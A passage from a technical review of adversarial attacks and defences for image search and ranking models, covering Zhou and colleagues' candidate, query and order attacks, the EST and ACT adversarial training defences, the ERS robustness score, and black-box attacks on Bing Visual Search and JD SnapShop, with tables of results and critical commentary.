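This attack transferred much better than those in the landmark experiments, and it also worked across datasets. Perturbations learned on Market1501 cut AlignedReID's R@1 on CUHK03 from 61.5% to 4.9%, although those learned on CUHK03 cut its R@1 on Market1501 only from 91.8% to 34.3%. When both the system and the dataset were different, HACNN's R@1 on CUHK03 fell from 48.0% to 3.6%.

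One possible reason for the difference is that the generator makes a new perturbation for each photograph, which is less restrictive than using one pattern for all of them. Another is that R@1 is a fragile measure, because an attack has to displace only the first result, and a collection of pedestrians contains many who look alike. Uniform noise at randomly chosen pixels, with a budget of 40, was enough to reduce AlignedReID's R@1 from 91.8% to 51.1%. Noise within a budget of 16 would presumably do less, but Wang and colleagues give no figure for it, so we can't tell how much of the transferred damage came from general sensitivity to noise. They also report transfer results only for their own attack, which makes it hard to tell how much the three-scale design helped.

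### Moving a chosen item

Some attacks aim only to move one chosen item up or down the list, rather than to spoil the results as a whole. Zhou and colleagues were the first to study these attacks systematically, in the 2020 paper that introduced the candidate attack and the query attack.

They derive the attacker's loss from a set of inequalities. Candidate c comes first for query q if d(q, c) < d(q, x) for every other candidate x, and each term of the loss measures how far one inequality fails. For a whole set of queries Q in a collection X, the loss for raising c is

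L_raise = Σ over q in Q, Σ over x in X of [d(q, c) − d(q, x)]+

To lower c, the attacker reverses the signs:

L_lower = Σ over q in Q, Σ over x in X of [d(q, x) − d(q, c)]+

The query attack has the same form, except that the attacker changes q and adds up the terms for the chosen candidates. With the largest perturbation budget, 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, PGD takes 30 steps of 0.01.

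Geometry partly explains why one candidate is harder to raise for many queries than for one. Suppose two queries are 1.0 apart and each has a rival candidate at a distance of 0.3. The distances from the attacker's candidate to the two queries must add up to at least 1.0, so it can't be within 0.3 of both. It therefore can't rank first for both queries, however large the perturbation budget.

In a query attack, the term that keeps the other top results roughly in place enters the loss with a weight ξ:

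L = L_attack(q, C) + ξ · L_raise(q, C_SP)

Here C is the set of chosen candidates, and C_SP contains the five other candidates that ranked highest for the original query. The constant ξ controls the penalty for disturbing their ranks.

Raising ξ to keep the original top results in place weakened the attack considerably. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3 and ξ at zero, Zhou and colleagues raised a candidate from an average normalised rank of 50% to 0.2%, but the original top results sank to 33.6%. With ξ at 1, the candidate reached 6.3% and the top results stayed at 3.6%. With ξ at 10,000, the top results barely moved, at 0.1%, but the candidate rose only to 37.9%.

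The extra term weakens the attack even more when the goal is to lower a candidate. The attack moved the candidate from 0.5% to 94.1% without the term, but only to 8.6% with ξ at 100, the value used in the main experiments. This makes sense because the candidates to be lowered came from the top 1% of the list, so they are likely to lie close to the results that the attacker wants to keep in place.

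### White-box results on three collections

Zhou and colleagues tested their attacks on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and on Stanford Online Products, a set of 120,000 product photographs from eBay. The table gives average normalised ranks for attacks on ordinary rankers, with one query and one candidate at a time. Candidates that the attacks were meant to raise started at 50%, while those they were meant to lower started at about 2% in the candidate attack and 0.5% in the query attack.

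| Collection | Budget | Candidate attack, raising | Candidate attack, lowering | Query attack, raising | Query attack, lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 44.6% | 3.4% | 45.2% | 0.9% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.1% | 93.9% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | 36.6% | 5.6% | 39.4% | 2.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 1.3% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 12.6% |
| Online Products | 0.01 | 0.0% | 99.7% | 4.8% | 54.9% |
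| Online Products | 0.06 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.1% | 73.8% |

A budget of 0.01 hardly affects the digits but is enough to move a product photograph from the middle of the list almost to the top, or from near the top almost to the bottom. The 0.0% is a rounded average, so it doesn't guarantee first place. In a list of 60,000 products, an average just under 0.05% would be around 30th place. When a single alteration had to raise a photograph for ten queries at once, the photograph reached 2.6%, which would be about 1,560th in such a list.

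In one MNIST example from Zhou and colleagues, the query is a handwritten 9 and the attack moves an image of a 7 from position 2,576 to first place.

### The transfer table

To test transfer, Zhou and colleagues trained three rankers on MNIST. LeNet is a small, early design. C2F1 has two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and ResNet-18 is a deeper network with a higher capacity. They crafted altered candidates on each ranker and measured the normalised rank on all three:

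| Attack | Crafted on | Rank on LeNet | Rank on C2F1 | Rank on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising, from 50% | LeNet | 16.6% (white-box) | 35.1% | 34.3% |
| Raising, from 50% | C2F1 | 28.6% | 2.1% (white-box) | 31.3% |
| Raising, from 50% | ResNet-18 | 24.4% | 27.0% | 2.2% (white-box) |
| Lowering, from 2.1–2.5% | LeNet | 63.7% (white-box) | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Lowering, from 2.1–2.5% | C2F1 | 9.1% | 93.9% (white-box) | 9.3% |
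| Lowering, from 2.1–2.5% | ResNet-18 | 9.9% | 11.8% | 66.7% (white-box) |

A candidate crafted on C2F1 and tested on ResNet-18 rises in the ranking from 50% to 31.3%, a gain of 18.7 percentage points. A white-box attack on ResNet-18 reaches 2.2%, a gain of 47.8 points, so the transferred attack achieves about 39% of the white-box gain. For the other pairs of models, this share ranges from 31% to 77%. It is highest for attacks transferred to LeNet, partly because the white-box attack on LeNet is less effective.

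Far less of the lowering attack's effect transfers. A candidate crafted on LeNet moves down C2F1's ranking from 2.1% to 10.0%, while a white-box attack moves it to 93.9%, so less than a tenth of the effect transfers. No pair of models transfers more than about 12%.

Judging by these percentages, promotion seems to transfer better than demotion, the reverse of what the analogy with targeted attacks on classifiers implied, though the structure of MNIST probably explains some of the gap. About a tenth of the images show each digit, and a good ranker puts nearly all the images of the query's digit first. A candidate that falls from 2% to about 10% has therefore dropped roughly to the end of its own digit's group. For it to fall much further, the target model would have to mistake it for a different digit.

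The surviving shares are also a poor guide to an attack's practical effect. In a list of 10,000 images, 31.3% is position 3,130. A seller gains nothing by rising there from 5,000th, because no shopper will scroll that far. A fall from 2.1% to 10.0% moves a product from 210th to 1,000th. An attack that pushed a product from 5th to 50th would succeed even if it had lost most of its white-box effect. It is uncertain whether a transferred attack could do this, because the table reports only averages for candidates from the top 1%.

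Demotion is also weaker evidence than promotion that models share adversarial directions. A candidate near the top has little room to rise, so almost any disturbance will lower its average rank. The table has no row for random noise of the same size, and noise might account for some of the fall to 10%. A candidate that starts in the middle can move either way, so random changes should roughly cancel out. The consistent rise from 50% to between 24% and 35% is therefore better evidence of transfer.

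Altered queries transferred less well than altered candidates. On another network, the raising attack moved the chosen candidate's rank only from 50% to between 40.4% and 45.8%, and the lowering attack moved it from 0.5% to between 0.8% and 1.9%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to the term that protects the other results.

They also conclude that ResNet-18 is less susceptible to attack because of its better design and higher capacity. The table only partly supports this. LeNet resisted the white-box raising attack much better than ResNet-18 did, with a rank of 16.6% compared with 2.2%. The table better supports their conclusion that candidates crafted on ResNet-18 transfer best. This differs from classifiers, where Demontis and colleagues found that simpler surrogates generally worked best, but three networks are too few to settle the matter.

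The white-box entries for C2F1 match the earlier MNIST results at a budget of 0.3, so the transfer tests apparently used that budget too. It allows each pixel to change by up to 30% of the full brightness range, which would be obvious in a product photograph. The three rankers were also trained on the same small collection of digits. Zhou and colleagues report similar transfer between separately trained copies of C2F1, and between rankers trained with different losses or distance measures, but these tests use the same simple task. The experiment shows that candidate attacks can transfer between rankers, but it includes no example of a transferred attack that puts an item on the first page.

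### Universal perturbations and real systems

Zhou and colleagues also looked for a single perturbation that would raise many different candidates. They added up the raising loss over a random 5% of the MNIST test images and searched for one pattern r that minimised the total:

min over r of Σ over c in C of L_raise(c + r)

The pattern raised these images from 50% to an average of 18.1%. It raised a separate 5% of images, which were not used in the search, to 18.5%, so it exploited something general in how the ranker responds to digits. Zhou and colleagues note that images of the same digit vary little, which probably helped. The lowering version was much weaker, moving candidates from 0.6% to 9.5%, whereas perturbations made for individual images moved them from 2.1% to 93.9%.

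The paper presents universal perturbations as a sign that practical black-box attacks are possible. An attacker can reuse one perturbation on many images, but still needs the ranker's gradients to compute it, and the reported tests apply it to new images, not to new rankers. The cross-backbone results of Li and colleagues are better evidence about transfer between rankers, and they show that the attacks become much less effective.

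Zhou and colleagues infer from the differences between the three collections that real search systems could be easier to attack than their test rankers, because companies usually train on larger and more difficult data. The white-box results are consistent with this, but the product photographs differ from the digits in other ways besides difficulty. In 2021, they repeated the attacks on five collections and named input size as a second reason. Their digit images had 784 pixel values and their product photographs had 150,528.

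The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues implies that, if average weights are equal, the output moves in proportion to the budget times the number of pixel values. This comes to about 235 for a digit with a budget of 0.3 and about 1,505 for a product photograph with a budget of 0.01, so the output would move more than six times as far for the photograph. Real networks are not linear and their weights differ, but image size alone could plausibly produce a large part of the gap.

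The inference also concerns attackers with white-box access. A ranker that is easy to attack through its own gradients may still be hard to attack from a surrogate, as VGG-16 was with the disguised queries. The 2021 study does not resolve this, because Zhou and colleagues left transfer attacks out of their robustness score. They reasoned that a model able to resist simple white-box attacks would probably resist harder ones too. That is a reasonable way to test a defence, but it does not measure how well an altered product photograph transfers from one ranker to another.

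## 2020 and 2021: the first adversarial training for image rankers

Researchers applied adversarial training in 2018 to recommender systems, which rank items for a person instead of a query. Zhou and colleagues applied it to image rankers in the 2020 paper that introduced the candidate and query attacks, and published a much stronger version in 2021. Training failed when they simply put a ranking loss into Mądry and colleagues' method, so most of their work on defence was to find an attack that a ranker could learn from.

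### Recommenders

A common type of recommender, called matrix factorisation, stores a vector p_u for every user u and a vector q_i for every item i, and scores the pair by the product p_u · q_i. Developers often train it with a loss called Bayesian personalised ranking, which is small when an item i that the user has chosen scores well above an item j that the user has not:

L = −ln σ(p_u · q_i − p_u · q_j)

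The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

*Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* (He et al., 2018) perturbed a recommender's parameters, which are the vectors it stores for users and items. The model's input is a pair of ID numbers, which can't be changed slightly because a different number means a different user or item. On data from the location-sharing service Gowalla, changes of size 0.4 to each vector lowered nDCG by 1.6% when their direction was random and by 21.2% when it was the most damaging one.

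Their training method adds a second term to the loss, computed with perturbed parameters:

L(Θ) + λ L(Θ + Δ)

Θ stands for the parameters, λ for the weight of the second term, and Δ for a single step of length ε along the gradient, in the direction that raises the loss. Adversarial training improved ranking quality by 11.2% on average over ordinary training when there was no attack. Sellers and users can't normally edit a recommender's stored vectors, so the method protects mainly against overfitting.

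Some recommenders also use product photographs, which attackers can edit. Tang, Du and colleagues (2018) studied one such recommender in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*. It combines each item's own vector with a feature vector that an image network computes from the item's photograph. In their example, edits within a pixel budget of 0.007 pushed a picture that a user had liked below pictures the user had not chosen.

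Their defence perturbs the feature vector, not the pixels, during training. Retraining the image network on sparse data about users' choices could have caused overfitting, and computing gradients through it at every step would have been slow. The defence makes the recommender less sensitive to small errors in the features, but a small change in the pixels can still cause a large change in the features because the image network is unchanged.

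*An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (2020) found that replacing a recommender's image network with an adversarially trained one does not guarantee protection, even against attacks that seldom change the label the network assigns. The damage to the recommendations depended more on how much the attack changed the features than on how often it changed the label. A network can therefore be robust as a classifier and still give a ranking system features that an attacker can manipulate.

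### Why the direct method failed

In the supplement to their 2020 paper, Zhou and colleagues describe a direct adaptation of Mądry and colleagues' method. It keeps the min-max form and lets the attacker alter the query:

min over θ of E [ max over r of L(q + r, p, n) ]

L is the triplet loss and r is a perturbation within the budget. The training loss diverged every time, possibly because the adversarial examples were too strong. They also tried the earlier method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which mixes the ordinary loss with the loss on examples made in a single gradient step, and the loss diverged again. Single-step attacks are usually weaker than PGD, so the strength of the examples may not fully explain the divergence.

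The 2021 paper describes the failure differently. Zhou and colleagues now report that excessively hard examples caused model collapse.

The triplet loss suggests why this could happen. Suppose an attack leaves the match at a distance of 1.1 from the query and the non-match at 0.3. With β = 0.2, the loss is 0.2 + 1.1 − 0.3 = 1.0. A collapsed ranker is useless because it maps every image to the same point, but its distances are all zero, so its loss is 0.2 for every triplet under any perturbation. If the attack keeps the average loss above 0.2, training can therefore reduce the loss by collapsing the ranker.

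It is unclear whether the two papers describe the same failure. A collapsed ranker's loss settles near β rather than diverging. Neither paper gives figures for the failed runs.

### Moving every image as far as possible

Zhou and colleagues wanted one defence against all of their attacks. Raising a candidate's rank and lowering it require moving its embedding in different directions, but both require moving it a long way. They reasoned that a ranker whose embeddings barely move under attack would resist all the attacks.

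Their defence, later named the embedding-shifted triplet (EST), first attacks each image in the triplet separately. For an image x, it uses PGD to look for the perturbation that moves the embedding farthest from its original position:

r = argmax over allowed r of d(x + r, x)

It does this for the query, the match and the non-match, then takes an ordinary training step on the triplet loss of the three altered images. The attack does not use the loss, so it is not designed to produce the hardest possible triplet, and training converged.

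The table shows the 2020 results for candidate attacks with one query. Candidates to be raised started at a normalised rank of 50%, and those to be lowered started at 1% to 2%.

| Collection | Budget | R@1, ordinary → EST | Raised candidate, ordinary → EST | Lowered candidate, ordinary → EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.1% → 98.3% | 2.1% → 30.7% | 93.9% → 7.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 88.8% → 79.6% | 1.3% → 32.5% | 100.0% → 11.2% |
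| Online Products | 0.01 | 63.1% → 46.4% | 0.0% → 7.5% | 99.7% → 66.4% |
| Online Products | 0.03 | 63.1% → 46.4% | 0.0% → 0.7% | 100.0% → 91.7% |
| Online Products | 0.06 | 63.1% → 46.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 100.0% → 97.3% |

On MNIST, the defence keeps the attacked candidate at 30.7% instead of 2.1%, and R@1 falls by only 0.8 points. The results are much worse on product photographs, where the ranker loses more than a quarter of its correct first results and an attacker with a budget of 0.06 can still raise a product to 0.1%, or about 60th place in a list of 60,000.

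Zhou and colleagues infer that rankers trained on harder collections are harder to defend. But the product ranker may also have been harder to defend because it used Euclidean distance, which has no upper limit unless the vectors have a fixed length, while the MNIST ranker used cosine distance. On Fashion-MNIST, where they tried both distances with EST, the attack raised the candidate only to 32.5% with cosine distance but to 7.1% with Euclidean distance.

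In 2021, Zhou and colleagues repeated EST on the product photographs with all embeddings scaled to length one. R@1 was 46.0%, almost the same as in 2020. An attack with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03) raised the candidate only to 12.5% from the top of the ranking, compared with 0.7% in 2020. Other settings had also changed, so the scaling may not explain the whole improvement.

The supplement to the 2020 paper also contains an analysis of why the defended network is robust on MNIST. Its first-layer weights were closer to zero than those of the ordinary network. According to the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, a perturbation of a given size changes the output less when the weights are smaller.

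### Transferred examples against a defended ranker

The 2020 paper remarks that transferred examples lose much of their effect on a defended ranker. The numbers are in the supplement, where Zhou and colleagues trained several copies of their small C2F1 network on MNIST, some normally and some with EST. A candidate that started at 50% reached these ranks:

| Crafted on | Rank on an ordinary copy | Rank on an EST-trained copy |
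|---|---|---|
| A different ordinary copy | 22.6–27.9% | 44.0–45.3% |
| A different EST-trained copy | 36.8–37.3% | 39.6% |
| The same copy (white-box) | 2.1–2.7% | 30.3% |

Examples crafted on an ordinary surrogate raise the candidate by only about 5 points on a defended ranker, compared with 22 to 27 points on an ordinary one. The lowering attack also transfers less well to defended rankers, where candidates fall only to between 3.1% and 3.4%, compared with between 9.4% and 13.5% on ordinary ones.

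An attacker who suspects that the target uses EST can train a surrogate with EST too. This roughly doubles the attack's gain, from about 5 points to 10.4. Tests that use only ordinary surrogates therefore overstate the protection, as they do for Mądry and colleagues' classifier.

The EST-trained surrogate is a worse choice against ordinary rankers, where its candidates reach only about 37%. This appears to conflict with the 2025 finding that adversarially trained classifiers make better surrogates. Part of the reason is that attacks on the EST-trained surrogate have little effect even on the surrogate itself. They move a candidate by 19.7 points there and by about 13 points on ordinary copies, so about two-thirds of the effect carries over, compared with 46% to 57% for ordinary surrogates. The EST-trained surrogate's perturbations may therefore be more general but weaker.

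These small networks share the same design and simple task, and the budget is apparently the large one, 0.3. The supplement has no equivalent table for product photographs, on which EST protected much less against white-box attacks.

### Two faults in EST

EST was slow to train and reduced ranking quality. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues traced these problems to two faults, both caused by EST moving embeddings without regard to direction.

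They call the first fault misleading gradients. When the triplet loss is above zero, a training step pushes the non-match directly away from the query's current position:

direction of the push on the non-match = (v_n − v_q) / ‖v_n − v_q‖

Here v_n and v_q are the two embeddings. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the query is at (0, 0) and the wrong product B is at (0, 0.8). If EST's attack moves the query to (0, 1.2) and B to (0, 0.9), training then pushes B down, away from the altered query and towards the query's original position. In the next round the attack may move the images in other directions, so the corrections keep changing too.

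The second fault is that EST wastes part of each training batch. Suppose B is wrongly ranked first, at a distance of 0.5 from the query, with the correct match A at 0.6. The loss is 0.3, so the ranker can learn from this triplet. If the largest available shift happens to move B out to 0.9 while A stays at about 0.6, the loss becomes [0.2 + 0.6 − 0.9]+ = 0, and the ranker learns nothing from a triplet it gets wrong. At other times, EST disturbs triplets that the ranker has already learned well.

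### The anti-collapse triplet

The replacement, called the anti-collapse triplet (ACT), leaves the query unaltered and attacks the match p and the non-match n together. It looks for the two perturbations that bring their embeddings as close to each other as possible:

(r_p, r_n) = argmin over allowed r_p, r_n of ‖f(p + r_p) − f(n + r_n)‖

Training then applies the ordinary triplet loss to the original query and the two altered images, which pulls the match towards the query and pushes the non-match away. Because the attack pulls the two images together, the ranker can learn to separate them only by relying on differences that a small perturbation cannot erase. Zhou and colleagues connect these differences with the robust features of Ilyas and colleagues.

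The attack's goal limits how hard its examples can be. If the attack moves the match and the non-match to the same point, they are equally far from the query, so the two distances cancel and the loss is exactly β. If it leaves a gap g between the two embeddings, their distances from the query differ by at most g, so the loss cannot exceed β + g. As the attack shrinks g, this upper limit falls towards β.

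In the two-dimensional example, A is at (0.6, 0) and B is at (0, 0.8), so they are 1.0 apart. If the attack can move each of them by 0.5, they meet at (0.3, 0.4) and the loss is 0.2. An attack that moved them the same distance to maximise the loss would push A out to 1.1 and pull B in to 0.3, for a loss of 1.0. ACT turns an easy triplet with no loss into a moderately hard one and reduces the loss of a very hard triplet towards β.

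This also removes most of the benefit of collapsing. A collapsed ranker has a loss of β on every triplet, which is about the same as the loss after a fully successful ACT attack. Training can reach a lower loss only by keeping some matches and non-matches apart.

### The Empirical Robustness Score

To compare defences, Zhou and colleagues introduced the Empirical Robustness Score (ERS), an average of ten measurements taken under white-box attack. Each measurement runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. Four come from their own candidate and query attacks, without the term that protects the other search results. Others come from Tolias and colleagues' disguised queries, Wang and colleagues' mis-ranking attack, and three further attacks on the query.

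The table shows how the score comes about for an ACT-trained ranker on the product photographs, with a budget of 8/255.

| Attacker's aim | Outcome | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a candidate from 50% by altering it | Reaches 24.1% | 48.2 |
| Lower a top candidate by altering it | Falls to 10.5% | 89.5 |
| Raise a candidate from 50% by altering the query | Reaches 22.7% | 45.4 |
| Lower a top candidate by altering the query | Falls to 9.4% | 90.6 |
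| Make the query match a random image | Cosine of 0.253 | 74.7 |
| Move the query's embedding as far as possible | Moves by 0.532 | 73.4 |
| The same attack, measured by R@1 | R@1 of 21.2% | 21.2 |
| Pull in wrong items and push away correct ones | R@1 of 21.6% | 21.6 |
| Move the query towards the nearest wrong item | R@1 of 27.8% | 27.8 |
| Push the first result out of the top four | Stays in 15.3% of cases | 15.3 |
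| **Average (ERS)** | | **50.8** |

The score of 50.8 is an average of ten measurements, so it doesn't mean that the ranker resists half of the attacks. The last four measurements, which concern the results that a user sees first, average only 21.5. The other six average 70.3, but some of them give high scores even when an attack does serious damage. If a top product falls 10.5% of the way down the list, the ranker still scores 89.5, although in a list of 60,000 the product would be in about 6,300th place.

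A nearly useless ranker can also gain points on the ERS. One of the EST-trained rankers that Zhou and colleagues tested on photographs of birds had an R@1 of 6.3%. Attacks could move a query's embedding by only 0.013, yet its cosine with a random image was 1.000, so the embeddings must have been nearly identical. This ranker's ERS was 20.6, of which 9.9 points came from the small shift. The ACT-trained ranker in the same setting had a lower ERS, 12.6, but a higher R@1, 18.5%. The ERS is therefore meaningful only alongside R@1 on unaltered images.

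### Results

The main comparison covers five collections. The test classes in CUB (photographs of birds) and CARS (photographs of cars) do not appear in the training data. The attacks had a budget of 77/255 on the two collections of small greyscale images and 8/255 on the others.

| Collection | R@1: no defence | R@1: EST | R@1: ACT | ERS: no defence | ERS: EST | ERS: ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
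| MNIST | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.6% | 13.3 | 40.5 | 78.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.6% | 78.6% | 79.4% | 4.5 | 36.4 | 67.7 |
| CUB | 53.9% | 8.5% | 27.5% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 33.9 |
| CARS | 62.5% | 30.7% | 43.4% | 3.6 | 7.3 | 38.6 |
| Online Products | 62.9% | 46.0% | 47.5% | 4.0 | 31.7 | 50.8 |

Zhou and colleagues improved both robustness and ranking quality on all five collections by replacing EST with ACT. The difference is greatest on CUB, where the ranker lost most of its usefulness under EST and gained almost no robustness. But ACT still halves R@1 on unaltered photographs there. On the product photographs it lowers R@1 by 15.4 points, only slightly less than EST does.

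The size of ACT's lead depends on how the non-match in each triplet is chosen. The CUB figures above are for randomly chosen non-matches. With a method that often picks non-matches already far from the match, EST reached an R@1 of 37.6% and an ERS of 14.2, compared with 39.4% and 24.2 for ACT. Distant pairs are harder for the attack to merge, so ACT trains the ranker less in separating them. Choosing closer non-matches raised ACT's ERS to 39.4, but its R@1 was only 20.3%.

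Zhou and colleagues also tested their diagnosis of EST by repairing one fault at a time. They left the query unaltered, which should reduce the misleading gradients. This raised the ERS from 31.7 to 47.2 on the product photographs and from 5.3 to 26.6 on CUB, and R@1 rose slightly on both. To reduce the waste, they increased the margin β so that fewer triplets have zero loss. On Fashion-MNIST, raising the margin from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the ERS from 36.4 to 63.9 and lowered R@1 from 78.6% to 77.1%. These are good tests because each changes a single part of the method, though the second covers only one collection.

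Another experiment undermines the idea behind EST, that small shifts are enough for robustness. A variant that directly penalises movement cut the largest shift on Fashion-MNIST to 0.022, compared with 0.450 for ACT. But disguised queries still reached a cosine of 0.964 with their targets, and the ERS was 59.0, lower than ACT's 67.7. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a ranker can reduce its shifts by shrinking the whole embedding space. If the images lie close together, even a tiny shift can change their order.

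Both defences need much more computation than ordinary training. With 32 PGD steps, each update takes about 33 gradient computations instead of one. A single-step attack needs far less computation, but using it to train ACT on the product photographs lowered the ERS to 40.5, while raising R@1 to 53.6%. On CUB, single-step EST had an ERS of 3.5, slightly below that of a ranker with no defence.

### Can white-box tests stand in for black-box ones?

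The ERS uses only white-box attacks because Zhou and colleagues expect a ranker that resists them to also resist transferred and other black-box attacks, which are harder to carry out.

The argument is sound if the white-box attack finds the worst perturbation within the budget, because a transferred perturbation must fit the same budget and so cannot do more damage. But PGD follows gradients and may miss the worst perturbation. Some defended networks have gradients that are close to zero or point in unhelpful directions, which is called gradient masking. PGD then fails even though damaging perturbations exist, and an attacker might find one using a surrogate with better gradients.

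Two results suggest that EST's robustness, where it exists, is not an illusion caused by masking. One sign of masking is a transferred attack that does better than a white-box one, but on MNIST the white-box attack on EST raised the candidate to 30.3%, compared with 39.6% for the best reported transfer (lower is stronger). Another sign is an attack that keeps failing as its budget grows, but on the product photographs larger budgets defeated EST almost completely.

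There is less evidence for ACT. Its robustness also falls as the budget grows, which is reassuring, but neither paper reports transferring an attack to an ACT-trained ranker. Zhou and colleagues started PGD from the unaltered image each time, whereas Mądry and colleagues tested their classifier with many random starting points.

PGD also clearly underperformed in one case in the 2021 paper. On CARS, with no defence, a query attack that protects the other results moved its candidate down to 10.0% in the ranking with a budget of 2/255, but only to 3.8% with 8/255. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so the weaker result can't mean that the ranker was more resistant. Zhou and colleagues explain that a large early change to the query triggers the penalty for disturbing the other results, which then dominates the search. The ERS avoids this problem because it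 omits the penalty, but the case shows that a weak white-box result can reflect a poor search.

Even with a perfect search, the ERS would give only an upper limit on the damage from transfer, so it would not show which of two defences resists transfer better. A white-box score could also miss the kind of trade-off that Zimmer and Karame found in classifiers, between resisting transfer attacks and resisting query attacks.

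The limit is also loose for the rankers that matter most in practice. An ACT-trained ranker with an ERS of 33.9 on CUB does not resist the white-box attacks well, so we can infer little from those results about transferred examples, which might do almost as much damage or very little. Zhou and colleagues list as future work whether transferable perturbations and black-box attacks still succeed against a strongly defended ranker.

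## 2021 to 2026: black-box attacks on image search services and image-text models

In 2021, researchers began to attack image search services that they could only query, including Bing Visual Search and JD SnapShop, the image search of a large Chinese online retailer. Some of these attacks combined transfer with queries, and others used queries alone. Later studies measured transfer without queries in hash-based search, in models that match images with text, and in search over document screenshots. Transferred attacks succeeded from 0% to about 85% of the time, depending on the models and the attacker's goal.

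### What a visible results list reveals

A search service shows a short list of images, without similarity scores or the order of the rest of the collection. An attacker who wants the original results to disappear could check after each query whether they have gone, but almost every small change to the image would give the same answer, "not yet". Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *QAIR*, built a graded loss from the lists. It compares the top K results before and after the change:

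L = Σ over original results of (weight of old position) × (weight of new position)

A result that has left the list adds nothing to the loss. The weights roughly halve with each position, so with K = 16 the first three are about 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Suppose only the original first result is still in the list. If it is still first, the loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it has moved to second, the loss is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The attacker therefore learns that the change helped, even though the two lists still have one image in common.

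*Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that alters the query so that chosen products change places among themselves while staying near the top, since a product's position affects its sales. With white-box access, the attacker minimises the sum of a triplet-like term for every pair of products in the wrong order. Some orders are impossible. For example, if three embeddings lie on a straight line, no query can be farther from the middle one than from both of the others.

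An attacker without access to gradients or distances can still score the visible list. Each pair of chosen products counts as +1 if both are visible and in the order the attacker wants, and as −1 otherwise. The score is the average over all pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the list shows A, B, C, D, E and the attacker wants A, E, D, C, B. Only the four pairs that include A are in the right order, so the score is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. If an altered query produces A, E, D, C but pushes B off the list, the six pairs without B are right and the four with B count as −1, so the score is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

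Neither score can guide an attacker whose product ranks below the cut-off. If a service shows 50 results, the list does not change when a product climbs from 900th place to 60th. Both attacks avoid this problem by altering the query and working with items that are already visible. A seller who alters a photograph to raise an obscure product gets no feedback until the product enters the visible results, and so depends more on transfer.

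### How much of QAIR's success comes from transfer

QAIR uses a surrogate model to decide which changes to try. To build the surrogate, Li and colleagues query the target with an arbitrary image, pick ten images from the results, query the target with each of those, and repeat, for 1,111 queries in total. They then train the surrogate with a triplet loss. Each triplet consists of a query and two images from its results, and the higher-ranked image should be closer to the query.

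In each round of the attack, a white-box attack on the surrogate gives a direction u. The attacker then queries the target with the current image x and with a version moved slightly along u, and estimates the gradient of the loss:

g = [L(x + σu) − L(x)] / σ · u

Here σ is the size of the trial step. The attacker then moves every pixel by a fixed amount, using only the signs of the values in g. Since g is a multiple of u, the two queries determine only whether the attacker moves along u, against it or not at all, and the surrogate determines everything else about the direction.

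The main tests allowed a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13/255) and up to 200 queries per image. An attack succeeded if none of the original top 16 results remained in the new top 16. The table shows the success rate for different sources of directions and two versions of the loss.

| Directions from | Loss | CUB (birds) | Online Products | In-Shop (clothes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Count of shared results | 1% | 48% | 31% |
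| Ordinary ImageNet classifier | Count of shared results | 32% | 81% | 78% |
| Surrogate trained on the target's lists | Count of shared results | 37% | 84% | 84% |
| Surrogate trained on the target's lists | Weighted by position | 69% | 90% | 92% |

Using an ordinary classifier as the surrogate gives most of the benefit, and training the surrogate on the target's own lists adds only 2 to 6 points. Queries with random directions almost never succeed on the bird photographs but succeed fairly often on the products.

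Li and colleagues also tested transfer without feedback on the birds. The best transferred attack cut R@1 from 61% to 20%, compared with 16% for QAIR, so transfer alone achieved about nine-tenths of QAIR's drop. With 100 test images, the difference is four images. Feedback may matter more for removing all 16 original results, but they don't report that measure for transfer alone. Raising the limit from 200 to 1,000 queries increased QAIR's success rate on the birds only from 69% to 73%, which they attribute to the surrogate staying fixed during the attack.

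In the best-known result, QAIR succeeded against Bing Visual Search on 98% of 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, with an average of 33 queries each. An attack counted as successful if none of the original first 100 results appeared in the new first 100. The surrogate was an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and the perturbation budget was larger, at 0.1 (about 26/255).

An attack can meet this criterion even if all 100 new results show the same thing as the old ones, because Bing has thousands of similar pictures for many queries. Li and colleagues show examples of this and count them as practical failures. They don't report results for a transfer-only attack or random noise on Bing, so we can't tell how much transfer contributed to the 98%. They warn that some of the altered images may stop working within days, because Bing updates its engine frequently.

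### Reordering products on JD SnapShop

In its black-box form, the order attack relies only on queries and uses no surrogate model. Zhou and colleagues first tested it on their own ranker for the Online Products photographs, with up to 1,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 4/255. With five chosen products and 50 visible results, the average score was 0.29. With 25 chosen products it was 0.13, and it fell to 0.03 when only 25 results were visible.

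A larger perturbation budget sometimes made the attack worse. With a budget of 16/255 and the whole ranking visible, one version scored 0.37 for five products, but their average rank fell to about 1,279. When only 50 results were visible, the same version scored 0.15 because the products often fell outside those 50.

JD SnapShop returns 50 similar products for each uploaded photograph. In one demonstration, Zhou and colleagues used 200 queries to put the first five products into an order they had chosen. They then ran a larger test with at most 100 queries per attack and a random target order each time, and repeated it on Bing.

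| Service | Budget | 5 products | 10 products | 25 products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JD SnapShop | 1/255 | 0.390 | 0.187 | 0.039 |
| Bing Visual Search | 8/255 | 0.452 | 0.152 | 0.001 |

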